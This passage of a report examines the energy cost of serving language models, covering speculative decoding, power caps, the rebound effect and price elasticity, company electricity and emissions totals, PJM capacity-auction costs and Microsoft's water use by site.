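Ma and colleagues tested five types of drafter on 11 models. For a single request, the best drafter for each model saved a median of 54% of the accelerator's decode energy and shortened the wait between tokens. In a batch of 64 requests, the best one saved 15 to 52%, because batching already spreads much of the energy used to read the weights across requests. Drafters that propose long blocks of text could increase energy use at that batch size. Most of these tests used programming prompts, whose text is easy to predict. Every drafter had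 fewer guesses accepted in ordinary conversation, so savings should be smaller for a chatbot.

A poor drafter is easy to overlook because the service may still be fast. *Benchmarking the Energy Savings with Speculative Decoding Strategies* (2026) describes two methods that were faster than plain decoding on Vicuna-13B but used more energy. Operators have to track tokens accepted per pass and energy per token as well as speed.

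### Splitting prefill from decode

*DualScale* (2026) explains that when prefill and decode run on the same accelerators, a long new prompt can delay responses already being generated. Some providers therefore run prefill and decode on separate groups of machines and pass the KV cache from the prefill group to the decode group. The operator can then choose the hardware, batch size and power settings that suit each group's work, and expand either group separately.

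Masthan Ali and colleagues cite a system that splits prefill and decode between machines and produced 1.4 times the output at 20% lower cost. The main drawback is the delay in moving the cache between machines. *inference-fleet-sim* (2026), a planning tool, models this transfer as adding 1.8 times the duration of prefill, and rules out splitting if the first word must appear within 100 milliseconds. Splitting also fails when the mix of work changes. If users start asking for much longer answers, requests pile up at the decode machines while the prefill machines sit idle, wasting the energy the split was meant to save.

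### Power limits

An operator can make an accelerator draw less power by lowering its clock speed or by capping its power and letting the chip adjust its own clock. Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving*, use a simple model to show why this affects prefill and decode so differently:

E = A × f^(−β) + B × f^(1+α−β)

Here f is the clock speed, A is the power the chip draws regardless of clock speed, and B represents the power that rises with it. The exponent α reflects the higher voltage that faster clocks need. The exponent β measures how strongly the work depends on clock speed, and is about 1 for prefill and much lower for decode.

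For example, if A and B are equal, α is 1, and β is 0 for decode, lowering the clock by 20% reduces decode energy to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.82 of its former level. Decode doesn't slow down, because memory was already limiting its speed. Prefill takes 25% longer and uses slightly more energy, at 0.5 ÷ 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.025 times its former level.

Real chips behave like this only down to a certain power level, below which decode slows abruptly. Kim and colleagues found that fixing the clock too low cut output by about a third. They capped the decode machines' power just above that level, kept the prefill machines within a range of clock speeds, and tested this setup on eight Nvidia B200 accelerators running a large mixture-of-experts model. The server produced 20.4% more tokens per joule, so it used 17% less energy per token, and answers took 3.5% longer on average. Nvidia's own energy-saving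 profile produced 8.6% more tokens per joule, and answers took 5.2% longer.

The researchers work for Xenoscube, which has a commercial version of the controller, and they report that the gain was about five times smaller on a dense model. The right setting also depends on the model, its number format and the serving software, so an operator has to recalibrate after an update. Without recalibration, the first sign of trouble is a rise in the slowest response times, which an average can hide.

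Independent tests on older chips also found energy savings. Studies reviewed by Masthan Ali and colleagues found that power caps cut energy use by 22 to 35% and made runs 5 to 22% longer. In *Energy-Aware Scheduling for Serverless LLM Serving on Shared GPUs* (2026), a scheduler that lowers the clock speed during decode used 18 to 35% less energy than one that kept the chip's default clock policy.

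### Hardware and cooling

Yang and Armour served the same group of models on four platforms. A given model used from about half to 2.2 times as much accelerator energy on the other platforms as on the RTX PRO 6000, but the ranking of the models was almost identical on all four. A deployer can therefore compare models on whatever hardware it has and expect the order to hold elsewhere.

The comparison between machines is less certain because it depends on which components are counted. Nvidia's compact GB10 desktop used 0.61 times the energy of the RTX PRO 6000 when the researchers counted only the GB10's graphics processor, and 1.03 times when they counted its whole chip package, including memory. Models too large for the accelerator's memory were a worse problem. When part of the weights had to stay in the host computer's memory, energy per token was 1.8 to 7.2 times what the researchers expected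 for a model of that size.

Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft cite tests in which an Nvidia B200 produced 2.8 to 3.4 times as many tokens as an H100. The newer chip also draws more power, so the gain in tokens per watt is smaller.

Electricity costs give owners little reason to replace a working machine. Yang and Armour estimate that, at the throughput of one RTX PRO 6000, accelerators cost $24,000 to $34,000 to buy and $500 to $1,700 a year in electricity. Even the highest annual electricity bill is about 7% of the lowest purchase price. Early replacement also adds embodied emissions, so operators usually do better to use their existing machines more fully.

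Oviedo and colleagues also cite savings of 15 to 20% from liquid cooling compared with air cooling. The possible savings depend on the building. Google's data centres have an average PUE of 1.09, meaning about 8% of their electricity goes to everything except the computers, so better cooling could save them little beyond the energy used by the servers' own fans. An older site with a PUE of 1.6 could save far more.

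### How large the combined savings are

Oviedo and colleagues collected published results and estimated how much measures already in use, or close to it, could reduce energy use within the next generation of models or hardware. They started from a median of 0.31 Wh for a short prompt to a large model. Each row of the table shows the effect of changing one type of measure while the others stay the same.

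| Type of measure | Examples | Estimated reduction | Median per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Smaller models trained on a larger one's output, lower-bit formats, mixture of experts | 1.5 to 10 times | 0.08 Wh |
| Serving | Routing, split prefill and decode, speculative decoding, cache management | 1.5 to 5 times | 0.11 Wh |
| Hardware and data centre | Newer accelerators, power management, cooling | 1.5 to 2.5 times | 0.16 Wh |

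Multiplying the upper ends gives a 125-fold reduction, which the researchers reject as unrealistic. They estimate a combined reduction of 8 to 20 times. The lower figure assumes modest gains of about 1.5, 2 and 2.5 times in hardware, serving and models, respectively, and the higher figure assumes gains of 2, 2.5 and 4 times. These projections draw on other people's results and assume that smaller models stay good enough. Nobody has metered the savings from all the measures together.

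Google has reported the largest reduction of any provider. Elsworth and colleagues found that the energy used by the median Gemini text prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. They attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to fuller use of the machines. They credit mixture-of-experts designs, lower-bit formats, speculative decoding, smaller models trained by larger ones, Google's own chips and software, and moving models between machines as demand changes, but they don't say how much energy each one saved.

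Google's 33-fold reduction is probably a poor guide to what other operators can achieve. It implies that the median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024, some 25 times the starting point that Oviedo and colleagues assumed for a well-run service, so much of the fall may have come from fixing an inefficient service. The median would also have dropped sharply if Google had moved most users from a large model to a small one, even if neither model had become more efficient. Elsworth and colleagues don't report whether the answers stayed as good.

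### Why savings do not multiply

Some measures, such as batching and speculative decoding, save part of the same energy. Both spread the energy of reading the weights over more tokens, so using one leaves less for the other to save. In tests by Ma and colleagues, speculative decoding saved 54% on Qwen3-14B with one request and 18% with 64. An operator that added together the full savings from both would overstate the total.

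Larger batches and lower power limits also make users wait longer, and all these measures together can add only so much delay before a service misses its speed targets. On the model where Ma and colleagues tested speculative decoding with lower clock speeds, speculative decoding left little room to lower the clock without slowing the answers.

A percentage saving on one component is a smaller percentage of the total. Accelerators used 58% of the energy of Google's median prompt, so a technique that halved accelerator energy and changed nothing else would save 29% of the total. Published savings also depend on the baseline. A company that was handling requests one at a time can get the 12.5-fold gain from a batching server, but a customer of a large provider's API almost certainly has it already.

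One measure occasionally strengthens another. Elsworth and colleagues note that a smaller model can run in larger batches and still meet the same speed target, so combining the two may save more energy than separate tests suggest. The only safe procedure is to add the measures one at a time and meter the service after each.

### What a saving can cost

Energy per task can fall because the service has become worse. Masthan Ali and colleagues sorted 63 of the studies they reviewed by the one type of measure each tested, and only 38 of those reported energy, accuracy and speed together. Their comparison tables have no column for safety. The Oxford benchmarks also have no separate tests of safety or of languages other than English, so a model that looks efficient on them may be unsuitable for a particular service.

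Safety checks use energy, so removing them can look like an efficiency gain. A provider that stops filtering messages, for example, uses fewer watt-hours per prompt. Other energy savings can also affect safety. A tool that compresses prompts by dropping short, common words could turn "do not give medical advice" into its opposite. A smaller or more heavily quantised model is not the system that passed the original safety tests, so the deployer should repeat them before switching. Energy comparisons are fair only if every option passes the same checks.

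Spare machines make a service more reliable but use power while they wait. Idle machines accounted for about a tenth of the energy of Google's median prompt, so removing them would save at most that much and leave nothing in reserve for a surge or a breakdown. Smaller services with uneven traffic have more to gain. Masthan Ali and colleagues report that one system that adds and removes machines with demand used about 25% less energy on average than a standard server. Switching off the last machine saves the most energy but makes the next user wait while the model loads.

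Energy-saving methods can work less well for people who use less common languages. Every trained drafter that Ma and colleagues tested had fewer guesses accepted in Romansh, a language of eastern Switzerland, than in English, so speculative decoding saves less energy and time in Romansh. Switching to a smaller model could also reduce quality more in a language that made up little of its training text, and an English benchmark wouldn't reveal this.

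The remedy is to test each language separately and use a larger model only where the results are poor. Suppose the Belgian furniture retailer finds that a model using 0.1 Wh per enquiry works well in Dutch and French but badly in German, which accounts for 5% of its enquiries. It can send the German enquiries to a model that uses 1 Wh. The average is then 0.145 Wh per enquiry, still 85% less than if the larger model handled them all.

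## Checking whether total consumption falls

As the customer-service assistant in the Montréal Declaration example showed, a service can become more efficient and still use more electricity. Its total depends on four factors:

Total electricity = prompts × tokens per prompt × energy per token × overhead

Overhead here covers everything beyond the machines' work on prompts, mainly cooling and idle servers.

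| Factor | What lowers it | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Reusing earlier answers, leaving the assistant off pages that don't need it | More users, more features that call the model |
| Tokens per prompt | Short answers, reasoning mode off by default | Reasoning, long documents, agents |
| Energy per token | Batching, smaller models, lower-bit formats, newer chips | Larger models, long contexts, half-empty servers |
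| Overhead | Better cooling, fewer idle machines | Uneven traffic, older buildings |

Efficiency engineers mostly change the last two factors. Product teams and users set the first two, and nothing in a data centre limits how far those can grow.

Suppose the Belgian furniture retailer's chatbot answers 20,000 enquiries a month, at 300 tokens each, 0.001 Wh per token and an overhead factor of 1.2. It uses 7.2 kilowatt-hours a month. A year later, the provider has cut energy per token by 40% and the overhead factor to 1.1, but the chatbot now answers 30,000 enquiries a month at 450 tokens each, so it uses 8.9 kilowatt-hours. Energy per token, including overhead, has fallen by 45% and energy per enquiry by 17%, but total consumption has risen by 24%, and a provider could accurately publish any of these figures.

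### A billion prompts a day

In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo and colleagues calculate that a service handling a billion ordinary prompts a day, with a median answer of 300 tokens, uses 0.73 gigawatt-hours daily. That is more than a 30-megawatt data centre uses in a day at 80% load.

They then estimated that, with all else equal, the daily total would rise to 1.7 gigawatt-hours if a tenth of the prompts became long reasoning prompts with a median of 5,000 tokens. The long prompts would account for about 60% of that, at roughly 10 Wh each. Applying efficiency gains of 1.5 to 3 times, a cautious version of the savings they think are within reach, reduced the total to 0.8 gigawatt-hours.

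| A billion prompts a day | Before efficiency gains | After efficiency gains |
|---|---|---|
| All ordinary prompts | 0.73 GWh | 0.33 GWh |
| One in ten a long reasoning prompt | 1.7 GWh | 0.8 GWh |

A provider that made both changes would use half as much energy for every kind of prompt but about 10% more electricity in total than when it started. On these figures, the heavier use cancels the whole saving once about one prompt in twelve is long.

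The researchers assumed that a tenth of prompts are long because this makes long prompts about half of all tokens, in line with traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to many models. Their own median lengths imply a share closer to two-thirds, so the 1.7 figure may be somewhat high. It also holds the number of prompts fixed, which is generous given that ChatGPT alone was receiving 2.5 billion prompts a day by July 2025.

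### What agents add

Agents increase the second factor much more than reasoning does. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, reasoning, agentic tasks and video generation can use up to hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. Bahi and colleagues estimate that an agentic workflow multiplies the energy of a single pass by "one to several orders of magnitude", depending on how many model and tool calls it makes. Their estimate is based on published data, not their own measurements.

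The ten-week record of one engineer's coding agent, described earlier, fits those ranges. The two estimates, 13 and 330 Wh per task, are about 40 and 1,000 times the 0.31 Wh of an ordinary prompt. If users of the billion-prompt service also gave it ten million such tasks a day, one for every hundred prompts, its daily total would rise from 0.73 gigawatt-hours to 0.86 on the lower estimate and 4.0 on the higher.

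An hour-long coding task is not a typical request for an agent, so the example is closer to an upper bound. But the gap between 0.86 and 4.0 comes from uncertainty about how much energy it takes to re-read cached text, and it is larger than any efficiency gain the provider is likely to make in a year. Measuring the energy agents use in service would improve forecasts of total demand more than refining the estimate for a chatbot prompt.

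### Company and worldwide totals

The largest AI companies publish their electricity use and emissions each year, and all the totals in the 2026 reports went up.

| Who and when | Electricity | Emissions | Efficiency gain reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2025 | +37%, to 43.6 TWh | +18% | Median Gemini prompt used 33 times less energy (year to May 2025) |
| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | +24%, to 37.0 TWh | +25% | Better cooling efficiency, energy-saving software |
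| Amazon, 2025 | Emissions from purchased electricity +34% | +16% | Newest AI chip writes over five times as many tokens per megawatt as the last |
| All data centres, 2025 | +17%, to 485 TWh | | Energy per AI task falling at least tenfold a year |

In *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, Google's chief sustainability officer, Kate Brandt (2026), confirms the 37% rise, the largest in the company's history. She also reports that operational emissions fell by 2%, which she presents as proof that Google can "decouple" its growth from its carbon footprint. Supply-chain emissions, which include making the servers, rose by 25%. ESG Dive gives the overall rise in emissions as 18%, which matches these two changes if the supply chain was about three-quarters of the earlier total. The decoupling therefore applies only to the smaller part of the footprint, and only after Google has counted its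 clean-power purchases.

Nearly all of Google's electricity goes to data centres. They used 42 terawatt-hours in 2025, more than double what they used in 2022, according to S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026). Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that efficiency improved that year, but the AI infrastructure grew faster.

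Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) attributes its 25% rise mainly to new data centres and to the accounting change described earlier, its decision to stop using certain renewable-energy certificates. With location-based accounting in both years, the figures in Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet* (2026) give a rise of about 14%. The fact sheet also reports electricity use per million dollars of revenue, which certificates do not affect. This rose from 75 megawatt-hours in the year to June 2020 to 131 five years later, as revenue doubled and electricity use rose 3.4-fold.

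Amazon's carbon emissions rose by about 16% in 2025, from 69.55 million to 80.85 million tonnes. Holmberg (2026), in *Google, Amazon emissions rise sharply, driven by AI boom*, reverses the two companies' figures, giving 18% for Amazon and 16% for Google. Amazon's emissions from capital goods, which include buildings and equipment, rose by 43%. In the last quarter of the year, Amazon added more than 1.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, which would use about 10.5 terawatt-hours a year at full power. Amazon's sustainability chief, Kara Hurst, expects data centres to keep increasing the company's footprint for years, according to McDonnell (2026), in *Amazon's rising carbon footprint 'not a one-year story,' CSO says*.

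The IEA expects AI-focused data centres worldwide to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030. In the United States, data centres contributed around half of the growth in electricity demand in 2025 (IEA, *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*).

The identity also gives a rough estimate from the worldwide figures. If energy per task fell tenfold in 2025 while AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity, they did about 15 times as much work, counted in tasks of the same kind. Major model providers reported three times as many active users, which leaves a fivefold rise in work per user, though some of that work was training rather than serving. The growth came more from heavier use than from new users.

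### From Jevons to the rebound effect

A rising total beside a falling energy use per task looks like a familiar pattern. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had not reduced Britain's coal consumption. They had made coal power cheap enough for new uses, and consumption had grown. People now call this outcome the *Jevons paradox*, and economists call the general mechanism the *rebound effect*. They measure it as a share of the saving that engineers expected:

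Rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

If a change is expected to save 100 kilowatt-hours but saves 70, the rebound is 30%. At 100%, nothing is saved. Above 100%, the efficiency gain has increased consumption, an outcome that Jevons described and economists call *backfire*.

*Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites a survey by Greening, Greene and Difiglio that separates direct, indirect and economy-wide rebound effects. If a cheaper model leads a company to send it more prompts, the rebound is direct. If the company spends the money it saved on flights, the rebound is indirect. The rebound is economy-wide when cheap computing changes which industries grow. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds a "spare time" rebound, in which people use the time a tool saves them to do other things that consume energy.

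According to *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025), a direct rebound requires that efficiency improves and that demand is elastic, meaning that people buy noticeably more when the price falls. Language models clearly meet the first condition, but there is much less evidence on the second than confident references to the Jevons paradox suggest.

### Growth that would have come anyway

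*Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026) lists efficiency techniques, notes that data-centre electricity use is still rising, and calls the pattern "consistent with a rebound effect". The pattern is equally consistent with no rebound, because people might have wanted far more AI in 2025 even if energy use per token had not fallen since the year before. Models improved, companies added assistants to existing products, and investors paid for the expansion.

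Google's total shows how little a rising figure can settle. Its electricity use went from about 31.8 to 43.6 terawatt-hours. Suppose, for illustration, that the company also doubled the computing it gets from each kilowatt-hour. It must then have done 2.7 times as much computing. Whether efficiency saved electricity depends on how much computing it would have done without the gain:

| Growth in computing without the efficiency gain | Electricity use without the gain | Effect of the gain |
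|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold, as actually happened | 87 TWh | Saved 43.6 TWh; no rebound |
| 1.37-fold | 43.6 TWh | Saved nothing; 100% rebound |
| None | 31.8 TWh | Added 11.8 TWh; 174% rebound |

Google's accounts would be identical in all three cases. The middle column is counterfactual, so even a very detailed annual report could not supply it.

Company totals have other problems as evidence about language models. They combine chatbots with search, video, ordinary cloud customers and, in Amazon's case, a delivery fleet. Work also moves between companies. Amazon estimates that its data centres process data 4.1 times more efficiently than customers' own, so when a bank moves its computing to Amazon, Amazon's electricity use rises and the world's may fall. Reporting boundaries also differ. Data centres that Microsoft owns account for only about 43% of the electricity it reports, according to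 S&P Global (2026), and the company leases a growing share of its capacity.

Meta's own account is somewhat better evidence because its engineers could see which projects went ahead once computing became cheaper. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* reports Meta's finding that its electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because those gains had encouraged "additional novel AI use cases". The engineers did not estimate how many of these projects would have gone ahead anyway, so Meta's experience supports the existence of a rebound but does not show how large it is.

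To measure how much lower prices increase usage, an economist needs a price change unrelated to demand. Ideally, a provider would cut the price of one model for some customers but not for comparable others, leave the model unchanged, and then count everyone's tokens, including those that customers stopped buying from rivals. Real price cuts usually arrive with a better model, which also increases usage. Revenue figures don't separate the two effects either. The IEA reports that the major providers' revenue rose fivefold in a year. If prices per token fell over that time, usage grew more than enough to offset the lower prices, but the revenue figure also includes customers who came for the better models.

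### How demand responds to price

Economists measure how strongly demand responds to price as an *elasticity*. An elasticity of 0.5 means that a 1% price cut raises use by about 0.5%. If an efficiency gain divides both the energy and the price of a token by g, and the elasticity ε is constant, total electricity use changes by a factor of g^(ε − 1). It therefore falls if ε is below 1 and grows if ε is above 1.

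*Photons = Tokens* (2026) argues that each tenfold cut in cost expands the market for tokens more than tenfold, which requires an elasticity above 1. Most of the estimates collected in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* are lower. The estimates come from the market for rented cloud machines, and the table applies them to a tenfold fall in the energy and price of a token.

| Elasticity | Market in which economists estimated it | Tokens used | Total electricity |
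|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Cloud machines at spot and on-demand prices | 3.2 times | −68% |
| 0.63 | Lowest average among groups of cloud machines | 4.3 times | −57% |
| 0.94 | Highest average among the same groups | 8.8 times | −13% |
| 1.2 | Amazon's early public cloud, 2013 | 16 times | +58% |

The highest estimate comes from the youngest market, when renting computers by the hour was new and customers were still finding uses for it. Language models today resemble that market more than the mature cloud, which is a reason to expect an elasticity towards the upper end. This is only an analogy, though, and *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* found no estimate even for matrix multiplication, the arithmetic that makes up most of a language model's work.

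The formula also assumes that the price falls as fast as the energy, and for many efficiency measures it doesn't, because chips cost much more than electricity. If electricity makes up 10% of the cost of serving, a power cap that halved the energy per token without changing the speed would cut the cost by 5%. Even with an elasticity of 1.2, use would then rise by about 6%, and total electricity would still fall by 47%. A smaller model or a larger batch that halves the machine time as well as the energy can halve the price. At the same elasticity, use then rises 2.3-fold and total electricity goes up by 15%.

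So the measures that save the most money carry the greatest risk of rebound, and providers adopt them first. Power limits, better cooling and switching off idle machines save less, but rebound offsets a smaller share of their savings.

Two features of the AI market complicate this. First, many users pay a flat monthly fee, so cheaper tokens change nothing for them until the provider raises their usage limit or makes longer answers the default. The rebound then depends on a product decision, which a deployer can see and refuse. Second, the IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last at least until the end of 2027. A provider with a backlog of work will fill any machine that an efficiency gain frees, so its electricity use will depend on how many chips it owns.

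### Reasons to expect slower growth

Past predictions of runaway electricity demand from computing have been badly wrong. Oviedo and colleagues cite a 1999 forecast that the internet could use half of the US grid by 2010, but data centres peaked at around 2%. A 2015 projection had data centres using 8,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, more than a quarter of the world's electricity, whereas the researchers put current estimates at 600 to 800. Both forecasts extrapolated the growth in computing but underestimated the gains in efficiency.

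*The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) shows how strong that second force can be. Data-centre workloads rose by 340% over the period it cites, while energy use rose by only 20 to 70%, which means energy per unit of work fell by 61 to 73%.

The record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that hold efficiency constant, but it is weaker evidence that growth will stay modest. The IEA's current projection for 2030, 950 terawatt-hours, is already above the range that Oviedo and colleagues give, and Berkeley Lab's central projection for the United States alone is 649 terawatt-hours. The IEA's forecast for 2025 was also about right. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* argues that the earlier pattern held because demand for computing was finite, whereas a reasoning model can always use more computing to think for longer, and that hardware and buildings are approaching physical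 limits. Buildings do have little left to gain, since Google's overhead is down to 9% of its computing energy, but the limit for models and software looks distant, given a tenfold annual fall in energy per task.

A second argument for calm is that ordinary text prompts account for a tiny part of data centres' electricity use. The IEA calculates that replacing every conventional web search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of what data centres use. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that ten billion short prompts a day would take 1.2 terawatt-hours a year, after modest efficiency gains. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, compares asking a chatbot ten simple questions to running a microwave for about ten seconds.

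This is right, and it should change what an assessor looks at. The electricity goes to training, video, reasoning and agents, which a figure for the median text prompt barely reflects. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe has little reason to feel guilty about it.

### Emissions avoided elsewhere

Companies also argue that AI cuts more emissions in other sectors than it causes, which is compatible with strong sustainability if the reductions are real. But company reports include two different quantities that need separate tests.

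The first is the emissions a company avoided in its own operations. Google reports avoiding 58 million tonnes in 2025 through efficient hardware and software and clean-power purchases, and claims that its footprint would otherwise have been five times larger. Microsoft similarly reports emitting 20 million tonnes, against a modelled 34 million without four of its measures. Both compare the actual year with one in which the company grew just as much without these measures. This assumes no rebound, as in the first row of the table above. If Google could not have afforded to run all its AI services on inefficient chips, it would have built fewer services, and part of the 58 million tonnes would not have been emitted even without the measures.

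The second quantity is the emissions customers avoided by using a company's products. Google's figure for 2025 is 41 million tonnes, from nine products: Google Earth, Nest thermostats, Solar API (a tool for planning rooftop solar panels), Ignite Energy Access, fuel-efficient routes and alternative route suggestions in its maps, Green Light for traffic signals, a project on aircraft condensation trails, and Waymo's self-driving cars. None of the nine is a chatbot, so any savings from them are not evidence that a language model offsets its own footprint.

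Brandt describes the 41 million tonnes as roughly three times Google's own emissions. According to a footnote, the comparison uses the company's "ambition-based" boundary, which leaves out some purchases, such as certain food, and credits some certificates (ESG Dive). Using Holmberg's figure of 18.8 million tonnes for the company, the ratio is 2.2. The claim for 2024 was 26 million tonnes from five products, according to SDG News' *Google's 2025 Environmental Report Reveals AI-Driven Climate Impact Amid Soaring Energy Demand*, so an unknown part of the increase comes from counting four more products.

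The calculation depends on a guess about what customers would have done otherwise. For fuel-efficient routes, Google explained in its 2023 report that it subtracted the fuel used on the routes drivers chose from predicted fuel use. Suppose a million drivers take a suggested route that saves 0.1 kilograms of CO2 each. By Google's method, the saving would be 100 tonnes. If 60% of them know the road and would have gone that way anyway, the suggestion saved 40 tonnes. If some people also drive more often because journeys are easier, it saved less.

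For solar panels the choice of period matters more. A roof that avoids two tonnes a year for 25 years counts as two tonnes on an annual basis and 50 on a lifetime basis. Google used the more cautious annual basis in its five-product total, according to a methodology note carried by The Pantagraph. But the installer, the panel maker and the homeowner can each claim the same two tonnes, so adding up their claims would count them several times. Google acknowledges that estimates of these enabled reductions are more uncertain than ordinary emissions accounting.

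An assessor reviewing a company's claim that its product reduces emissions should ask what the company assumed would have happened without the product, what share of the reduction it credits to itself, and whether the product is related to the model under review. The claimed reduction should be reported alongside the company's emissions, never subtracted from them.

The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption, if companies and governments remove the barriers to adopting them. That is about 3,600 terawatt-hours, nearly four times what the agency expects all data centres to use in 2030. The IEA also finds that faster economic growth from AI could raise global energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035, which might cancel or exceed the saving. It expects energy policy and energy technology to matter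 much more than either effect.

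## Who bears the local costs

Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity, but they use it in relatively few places. People who live near one are affected by its total electricity use, however little energy each prompt takes. A gas turbine without modern exhaust controls emits about 0.46 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour, according to a recent estimate. At that rate, generating the 0.24 Wh used by Google's median prompt would emit about a tenth of a milligram. The turbines that power one data centre in Memphis, close to residential neighbourhoods, emit an estimated 216 kilograms an hour.

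An average also combines very different sites. *Microsoft's climate-warming emissions surge 25%, driven by AI* (Nickelsburg, 2026) reports that Microsoft's data centres in central Washington run largely on hydropower. The company has also signed a letter of intent to use up to 1.35 gigawatts of computing capacity at a West Virginia campus that will run only on natural gas, with no grid connection. A model could use the same energy per prompt at both sites but affect the neighbours quite differently.

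### Electricity bills in the PJM region

PJM Interconnection runs the electricity grid across 13 US states and the District of Columbia. To secure enough power for the future, it holds *capacity auctions*, which pay plant owners to be ready to generate in a given year. Winning plants generally receive the same price, so when forecast demand rises and few new plants bid, customers pay more for the existing plants too.

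PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes about $6.3 billion of the July 2026 auction's $16.4 billion cost to existing and expected data centres (Southern Maryland News Net, *Data Center Power Demand Expected to Add Billions in Costs*, 2026). The monitor's president told Utility Dive (2026) that they accounted for $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the total cost of the last four auctions.

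The effect on a household is noticeable but smaller than those totals suggest. From January to July 2026, data centres added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to PJM's wholesale price through the capacity market, Utility Dive reports. For a home that uses 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, that adds about $110 a year if the utility passes on the full amount. The effect varies by state and utility. The total wholesale price rose by about $37 per megawatt-hour in a year, so these capacity charges account for at most 28% of the increase. The monitor's figure excludes any effect of data centres on energy and transmission prices.

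The research firm SemiAnalysis blames PJM for part of the cost, arguing that PJM undercounts the capacity of its existing power plants by about 4 gigawatts and that this cost customers about $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Even if that is right, data centres still matter, because underestimating supply makes each extra gigawatt of forecast demand more expensive. The grid is also under strain. Demand reached a record 168.2 gigawatts on 2 July 2026, while the auction that month brought in only 525 megawatts of new generation, according to Fortune (2026).

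Utility Dive reports that about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion the monitor attributed to data centres in the December 2025 auction was for sites that hadn't been built yet. Making a model more efficient doesn't lower that cost unless the provider, or the company that builds its data centres, also asks for less grid capacity.

The industry has responded with a voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge. *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable* (Chilsen, 2026), written for an Illinois consumer group, reports that the grid operator PJM interprets the pledge as requiring data centres to forgo compensation when PJM cuts their power. In August 2026 PJM asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to approve a firmer rule. From June 2027, new users of 50 megawatts or more would have to secure their own capacity or accept power cuts when the grid is under stress. PJM would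 stop buying capacity for those that accept cuts, so other customers would no longer pay for it. The plan relies on states to decide how utilities divide the remaining costs.

Regulators have not settled who pays. In September, FERC only partly approved a separate PJM plan to buy backup power because of concerns about how PJM would divide the cost, and PJM delayed the purchase (Howland 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). In November, state consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it removed data centres from the forecast (Howland, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). The credit-rating agency Moody's notes that other US power markets already require new large users to sign supply contracts that repay the cost of new plants over time.

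### Water in Phoenix

In July 2026 Microsoft first published electricity and water figures for each location where it owns data centres. The table covers six of these locations for the year to June 2025, with litres per kilowatt-hour calculated from Microsoft's figures.

| Location | Electricity (GWh) | Water withdrawn (million litres) | Litres per kWh | Recycled or other non-potable share | Water replenished (million litres) |
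|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 954 | 981 | 1.03 | None | 2,675 |
| Quincy, Washington | 1,382 | 1,292 | 0.94 | 74% | 833 |
| San Antonio | 1,441 | 420 | 0.29 | 79% | 922 |
| Singapore | 339 | 423 | 1.25 | 99% | None planned |
| Jakarta | 22 | 84 | 3.8 | None | None yet |
| Dublin | 1,309 | 18 | 0.014 | None | None yet |

Microsoft's data centers in Phoenix, a desert city, used 6% of the electricity and 21% of the water across all the locations the company lists. Each kilowatt-hour there took about 75 times as much water as in Dublin. Half of the water Microsoft withdraws comes from areas under high or extremely high water stress.

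The Phoenix total equals the use of about 2,400 American households at 300 gallons a day each, which is modest for a large city. In Quincy, a town of roughly 8,000 people, Microsoft's withdrawals equal the use of about 3,100 households, although three-quarters of that water is not drinkable. A given volume of water can therefore be a much larger demand on a small town than on a large city.

Microsoft responds with replenishment, paying for projects that return water to local watersheds. In Phoenix, it reports returning 2.7 times as much water as it withdrew. But a project can restore water in one part of a watershed while the data centre draws from another, and an annual total doesn't show whether the water returns in the hottest months. Using recycled water reduces demand on drinking supplies more directly. Microsoft relies on it almost entirely in Singapore but doesn't use it in Phoenix.

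The published figures don't include the local authorities' decisions. Without knowing how much each site's permits or supply contracts allow, and how much other users draw from the same source, nobody can tell how close Microsoft is to a limit.

### Using figures by location

A deployer that knows where its model runs can use these figures to estimate its local demand. The Belgian furniture retailer's chatbot uses 3 to 21 kilowatt-hours a month, which would take at most 0.3 litres of water on site at Microsoft's rate for Dublin, compared with 3 to 22 litres at the Phoenix rate. Neither amount matters to the local water supply, but the difference would be important for a deployer with a million times the traffic, and it makes Dublin the better choice for water. Moving the work there would also add to demand on Dublin's grid, so the electricity column needs the same scrutiny.

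Small sites can give misleading ratios. Jakarta's 3.8 litres of water per kilowatt-hour may reflect a site that was not yet busy, and Microsoft estimates water use from electricity consumption and cooling type where it has no meter data. Several years of figures would show whether the rate is typical.

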